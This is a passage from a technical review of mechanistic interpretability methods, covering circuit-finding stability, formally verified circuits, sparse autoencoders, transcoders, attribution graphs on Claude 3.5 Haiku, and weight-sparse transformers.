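In the largest model, two runs on words from the same band shared only about 56% of their edges. Using words from different bands lowered the overlap by about 2 more percentage points. A researcher who ran ACDC once on rare words and once on common ones would see very different circuits and might infer two mechanisms, even though nearly all of the difference would also have appeared between two runs on the same band. Accuracy hardly depended on which words the search used.

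The circuits are similar at coarser levels of description. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions reached only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. But in every model above 70 million parameters, including the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the shortfall. The circuits also share the important heads. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b with the attention pattern of an induction head appeared in every condition's circuit, so the searches kept finding the same copying mechanism with different connections around it.

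Testing whole nodes hides this variation. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each node in the common core, the core's accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the model. The range fell to 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only the edges ACDC had selected.

They also copied the residual stream at the last token from a run on one band into a run on another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied activation at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both runs used the same band. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the test used late layers (the last one in three of the five models), where the stream may already contain the answer regardless of how the model found it.

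Makou and colleagues also report that edges found for only one band, when added to the common core, helped other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own. This result is hard to interpret, because the gains they list equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuits, yet elsewhere they say such edges contribute almost nothing. The experiment seems to have added every edge outside the core. If so, it largely repeats the accuracy comparison in the table.

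Circuits did not always transfer well between bands, either. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits again transferred well, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

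A control experiment shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. In these models, circuits for the same cue had a mean overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different cues. Accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.577 when a circuit was used for the other cue. Real language models may separate their mechanisms less clearly.

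### Circuits with proofs

All of these checks use a finite set of prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit stays close to the model on infinitely many inputs. It uses a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region produces a forbidden kind of output.

To apply this to circuits, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network and define a large difference between their outputs as forbidden. This gives two guarantees:

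- Over inputs: the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance δ of the model's for every input in a small region around each example, with the ablated parts held at fixed values.
- Over replacement values: on each listed example, the circuit stays within δ of the model whatever values the ablated parts take, as long as some input in a chosen region would produce them.

Within that region, the second guarantee addresses the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found. Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on standard vision models from verification research, using the verifier α,β-CROWN. They report that even tiny changes to the input made circuits found by ordinary sampling unfaithful.

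The number of proofs needed depends on how small the circuit must provably be. For a model with n parts, a binary search takes a number of proofs proportional to log n, but it guarantees only that at least one part of the circuit can't be removed. Ensuring that no single part can be removed can take a number proportional to n². For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, the binary search would take about 15 proofs, while the stronger guarantee could take on the order of a billion. Each proof requires far more computation than a forward pass.

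This approach also suits language less well than images. A slightly altered image is still an image, but most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word, and a paraphrase may lie far outside the region the proof covers. Proving that a circuit is stable under small changes to embeddings would therefore not guarantee that it is stable under rewording.

A proof does not make the circuit unique either. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, x and y, and six parts. One part outputs y, two output x, two output x XOR y (1 if the inputs differ), and one always outputs 0. The model combines all six by XOR, which always gives y. The part that outputs y is a circuit by itself. Any pair of one x part and one x XOR y part also works, because x XOR (x XOR y) = y. This gives five circuits that are correct on every input and cannot be shrunk by deleting parts.

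### Noise, redundancy or an ill-posed question

Circuits might vary because the scores are noisy, because the model has interchangeable parts, or because the question has no single answer. Méloux and colleagues note that their measurements are consistent with the third explanation but don't prove it.

Noise should shrink with more prompts or better measurements. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's exact effect typically varied between prompts by about half its mean, while the EAP estimate often varied by more than its mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce those figures to about 5 and 10 per cent of the mean. Errors of that size mostly affect edges near the cut-off. Consistent with this, when Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by EAP-IG, edges found in only one condition tended to fall at or beyond the cut-off, while those found in every condition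 ranked well inside it.

The curvature errors that Zhang and Wang describe may not average out, even with more prompts. Méloux and colleagues built their circuits only from approximate scores, so it is unknown how much more stable the circuits would be if they were built from exact scores.

Noisy gradients can't explain all the variation, because ACDC uses no gradients and its IOI circuits still varied when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested heads. Redundancy would produce this effect, as in an OR gate, where either input is enough. But when a circuit's edges were removed from Makou and colleagues' models, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 per cent for the rest. A complete second copy of the mechanism would have kept the model working, so the redundancy must be partial, and any alternative circuit must share essential edges with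 the one removed. Makou and colleagues say that showing real redundancy inside the model would take targeted ablation of several circuits, which they did not do.

Compiled models provide the clearest evidence of an ill-posed question because their correct computation is known. In the model that computes the share of x's, zero ablation and corrupted activations require different circuits, and more data can't remove the difference. Specifying the ablation resolves that case, but the XOR example has five minimal circuits even with the ablation fixed.

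## From attention heads to features and replacement models

Even if a search returned the same faithful circuit every time, researchers would still have to explain what its parts do. Heads and MLPs are hard to explain because each one serves many purposes. A single MLP in GPT-2 Small, for example, contains 3,072 neurons. From 2024, several groups rebuilt the computational graph out of features, each meant to represent one concept.

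Single neurons are an obvious smaller unit, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Each neuron then contributes to many concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

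x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The v's are the feature directions, the f's are their activations on this input, b is a constant and ε is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training makes ε small while penalising large f's, so most f's are zero on any given token.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE might approximate the activation (1.5, 1.9) as 0.3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 1.6). The feature (0, 1) is then inactive, and the error is (0, 0.3). Researchers then label each feature, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active.

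### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as the nodes of a circuit. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, but the reconstruction errors still accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, so they made each error a node too. The features and the error add up to the original activation, so the graph still describes the original model.

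They scored the nodes by attribution patching. The estimates were accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they switched to integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept every node whose average score exceeded a threshold in absolute value, then scored and filtered the edges similarly. Zhang and Wang point out that an SAE's activation function also adds curvature, and they leave measuring how much to future work.

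The main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". In the 2025 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues added Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs that Google had released. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. For Gemma, the corresponding numbers were about 500 and 50,000.

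This comparison favours features in one respect, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream badly damaged the circuits. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes and neurons aren't comparable. They also tested only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test prompts used different words.

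For a closer reading, they picked circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start and end of the clause between the subject and the verb, and others promote the matching verb form. This account of the task is plausible, but each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### Editing a classifier through its circuit

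Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to edit classifiers, a method they call SHIFT. They trained classifiers on the activations of both models to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincide in these data, so a classifier can rely on either. They found a circuit for each classifier, inspected its features and deleted those that seemed irrelevant to the profession (55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma).

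The table gives accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The ideal gender accuracy is 50 per cent, which would mean that the classifier's answers carry no information about gender:

| Method | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
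| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 50.1 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

SHIFT with retraining matched a classifier trained on balanced data, and deleting random features changed almost nothing. But concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts, removed most of the bias too, and it doesn't use a circuit. Gender is also probably easy to isolate, since words such as "she" and "his" reveal it.

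The same paper also automated the choice of which behaviours to study. Marks and colleagues grouped passages from a large text collection by how Pythia-70M processed them, then found circuits for thousands of these groups. One group consisted of sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Its circuit combined a general feature for "what comes next" with several features that each copy one narrow pattern. The researchers describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

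The method takes a lot of compute on larger models because it needs three SAEs at every layer. According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, the SAEs usually have more parameters than the model itself.

### Transcoders

SAEs describe the activations before and after an MLP but not how the MLP turns one into the other. A feature usually involves many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the input. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt, but not whether it always does so or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

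*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) dealt with this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a much wider MLP trained to produce the original's output from the same input while keeping most of its units at zero. Each unit is a feature with an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output.

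Since the residual stream is a sum, the direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token is simple to compute:

edge = (earlier feature's activation) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

For example, if the decoder vector is (1, 2) and the encoder vector is (0.5, 0.5), their dot product is 1.5. An activation of 2 then adds 3 to the later feature's input. The activation depends on the prompt, but the 1.5 is fixed, so researchers can study the connection without choosing any prompts. For paths through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's weights and how strongly it attends to the earlier token.

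Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether these connections reveal what a feature does by guessing the meaning of features in GPT-2 Small without reading the texts that activate them. One feature's strongest inputs came from semicolons, years, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts.

They also returned to Greater-Than and replaced the layer 10 MLP with a transcoder. Recovering most of the model's performance took only a handful of transcoder features but many more neurons. The most important features respond to years within some range and raise the logits of later years. However, the full transcoder performed worse than the original MLP, and one of its features noticeably hurt performance.

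In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. At the same sparsity, transcoders disrupted the models' predictions no more than SAEs did, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended this approach to a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which replaces all the model's MLPs at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features. To explain one output on one prompt, they take these steps:

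1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation factors, the amounts by which each layer rescales the stream.
2. Build a local replacement model, which has transcoder features instead of MLPs and keeps the recorded quantities fixed.
3. Add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the original MLP's output.
4. Compute the edges between all active features, input tokens, error nodes and output logits.
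5. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
6. Group and label the remaining features, then test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two features is linear. Each feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and the only non-linearity left is the threshold this input must pass for the feature to become active.

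An invented graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows how this works:

| Source | Activation | Target | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | "Texas" feature | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Error node | – | "Texas" feature | – | 0.6 |
| "Texas" feature | 3 | "Austin" logit | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "Capital" feature | 1 | "Austin" logit | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | "Austin" logit | 0.2 | 0.4 |

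The edges into the Texas feature add up to 3, which is its activation, and those into the logit add up to 4. To find each node's influence, Ameisen and colleagues divide the edges into every node by their total, using absolute values, and then add up the strengths of all paths to the output. The logit gets 0.6 of its input from Texas, 0.3 from "capital" and 0.1 directly from Dallas. Texas gets 0.8 of its input from Dallas and 0.2 from the error node. The influence of Dallas is therefore

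0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

while that of the error node is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so pruning would remove the error node first. The graph also makes a prediction. Setting the Dallas feature to zero should reduce Texas to 0.6 and the logit to 0.8 × 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.68, a fall of 58 per cent, provided that 0.6 is still above the Texas feature's threshold.

### What attribution graphs inherit from edge attribution patching

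Each weight in the graph is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the source's activation, so an edge is the source's activation times that gradient. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, and the 2019 head importance score uses the same kind of product.

An EAP score estimates an edge's effect through all the rest of the model, while an edge in an attribution graph gives only the direct effect on the next feature. Indirect effects appear as paths through the graph. EAP's estimates are wrong wherever the model is nonlinear, whereas the edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model. The graph still only approximates the original model, which may respond differently from its replacement.

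The method also works on a single prompt, so a researcher doesn't have to write a matched, corrupted version. However, without a second prompt for comparison, the graph includes features that the two prompts would share. For example, an attribution graph for an addition problem includes features for "this is a maths problem", which a comparison between two sums would cancel out.

### Tests in the original model

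In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The real graph for the Dallas prompt contains a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct route that bypasses Texas. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

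Another graph suggested that Haiku plans rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, but making the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

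Some interventions gave less clear results. When the model added 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one set of features that tracks the approximate size of the sum and another that tracks its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

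These tests are only partly independent of the graph. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed during interventions and usually changed several features together. They also tried different ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Features within that range can't respond to the intervention's indirect effects, so some agreement with the graph is guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence.

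### How closely the replacement matches the model

The local replacement model always reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, because the error nodes make up any difference. A stricter test is to run the transcoder without error nodes or fixed attention. In this test, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

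The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the small model, with 88 active features per token, and 21.7 per cent for Haiku, with 235. A graph's influence scores predicted fairly well how much suppressing one feature would affect another (rank correlation of 0.72). When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

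Letting features write to several layers shortens the paths through a graph. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer transcoder merged this chain into features at the first layer. The original model may actually amplify the signal layer by layer, in which case the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

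Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are cases where the method worked, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap comes from holding attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt". An induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" in the text promotes "Sally" in the output, not why the model attended to that word. Elhage and colleagues could already explain this in 2021, so the newer method explains less in this case. It would also miss part of the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name movers attend to.

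Attribution graphs fail on multiple-choice questions for a similar reason. When Haiku picks the option with the correct year for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer back to a feature on that option but doesn't show how the model selected it.

Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

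Inactive features are missing too, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features would otherwise be active. Finding them required a second prompt with an unknown name for comparison.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They handle this by grouping similar features by hand, which takes time and depends on the researcher's judgement.

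### Open-source tools

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude, but they can trace circuits in open models with *circuit-tracer*, a library that Anthropic released. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented it as a response to the difficulty of finding, viewing and checking feature circuits with tools spread across several libraries. The library computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users set features to new values to test an explanation.

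Building an attribution graph requires trained transcoders for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma-2-2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma-2-9B. After that, each graph takes little compute, while Edge Pruning must train new gates for every task.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts many of the resulting graphs. It also hosts a report in which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs.

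### Are learned features better than neurons?

The second track of MIB tests whether learned features correspond to the quantities that a model computes. Mueller and colleagues start from a proposed algorithm with named variables, such as whether to carry a one when adding two numbers. A method has to find where the model stores a given variable, and they test that location with interchange interventions.

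For example, 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If they copy the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such tests with the predicted output, here averaged over layers:

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
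| Mask over neurons | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Mask over principal components | 64 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| Mask over SAE features | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

The answer position comes from four-option school science questions. The best method, distributed alignment search, trains new directions for each variable. The others use a learned mask to choose among existing units. SAE features did no better than neurons (single coordinates of the activation). No method found the carry reliably, so the model may not use one.

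This result seems to conflict with the work on feature circuits by Marks and colleagues, which Mueller also helped lead, but the two studies used features for different purposes. In MIB, the researcher supplies the concept and training selects the units, so it doesn't matter whether a person can interpret them. Marks and colleagues wanted to find concepts that nobody had proposed in advance, and they could not interpret the neurons in their classifiers well enough to decide which to delete. MIB also tested general-purpose SAEs that other researchers had trained. Still, if SAE features were the variables the model computes with, they should have beaten raw coordinates.

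In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* posed a more direct challenge. Marks and colleagues had counted any coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including those of the residual stream and MLP outputs. The new paper instead traced circuits through the neurons inside the MLPs, after the activation function, where many values are close to zero. On the same subject–verb agreement benchmark, about a hundred of these neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. The paper also found small groups of neurons for the steps from city to state to capital, and changing them changed the model's answer.

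Much of the earlier advantage of features over neurons may therefore have come from the choice of neurons and of scoring method. Tracing real neurons requires no transcoder and leaves no reconstruction error in the MLPs. But a neuron can respond to several concepts, so a small circuit of neurons may be harder to read than a circuit of features of the same size.

### Training models to have small circuits

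All these methods try to make an existing model easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers instead trained new, small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

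To find a circuit, the researchers returned to learned masks. They froze the weights and trained a gate for each node, where a node is a neuron, a coordinate of the residual stream or a single channel of an attention head. A closed gate replaces the node's activation with its mean. The method is close to subnetwork probing, but the unit is much smaller and the network being pruned is already sparse. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar ability to predict text.

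Some of the circuits are simple enough to describe in full. One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron signals that there is a quotation mark, and another signals whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output. Unlike an attribution graph, this description explains why the head attends where it does.

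Sparse models need far more computation than dense models of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between their activations, so that changing an interpretable part of the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the dense one. The results are preliminary, and this approach again raises the problem of showing that a substitute works the same way as the original.
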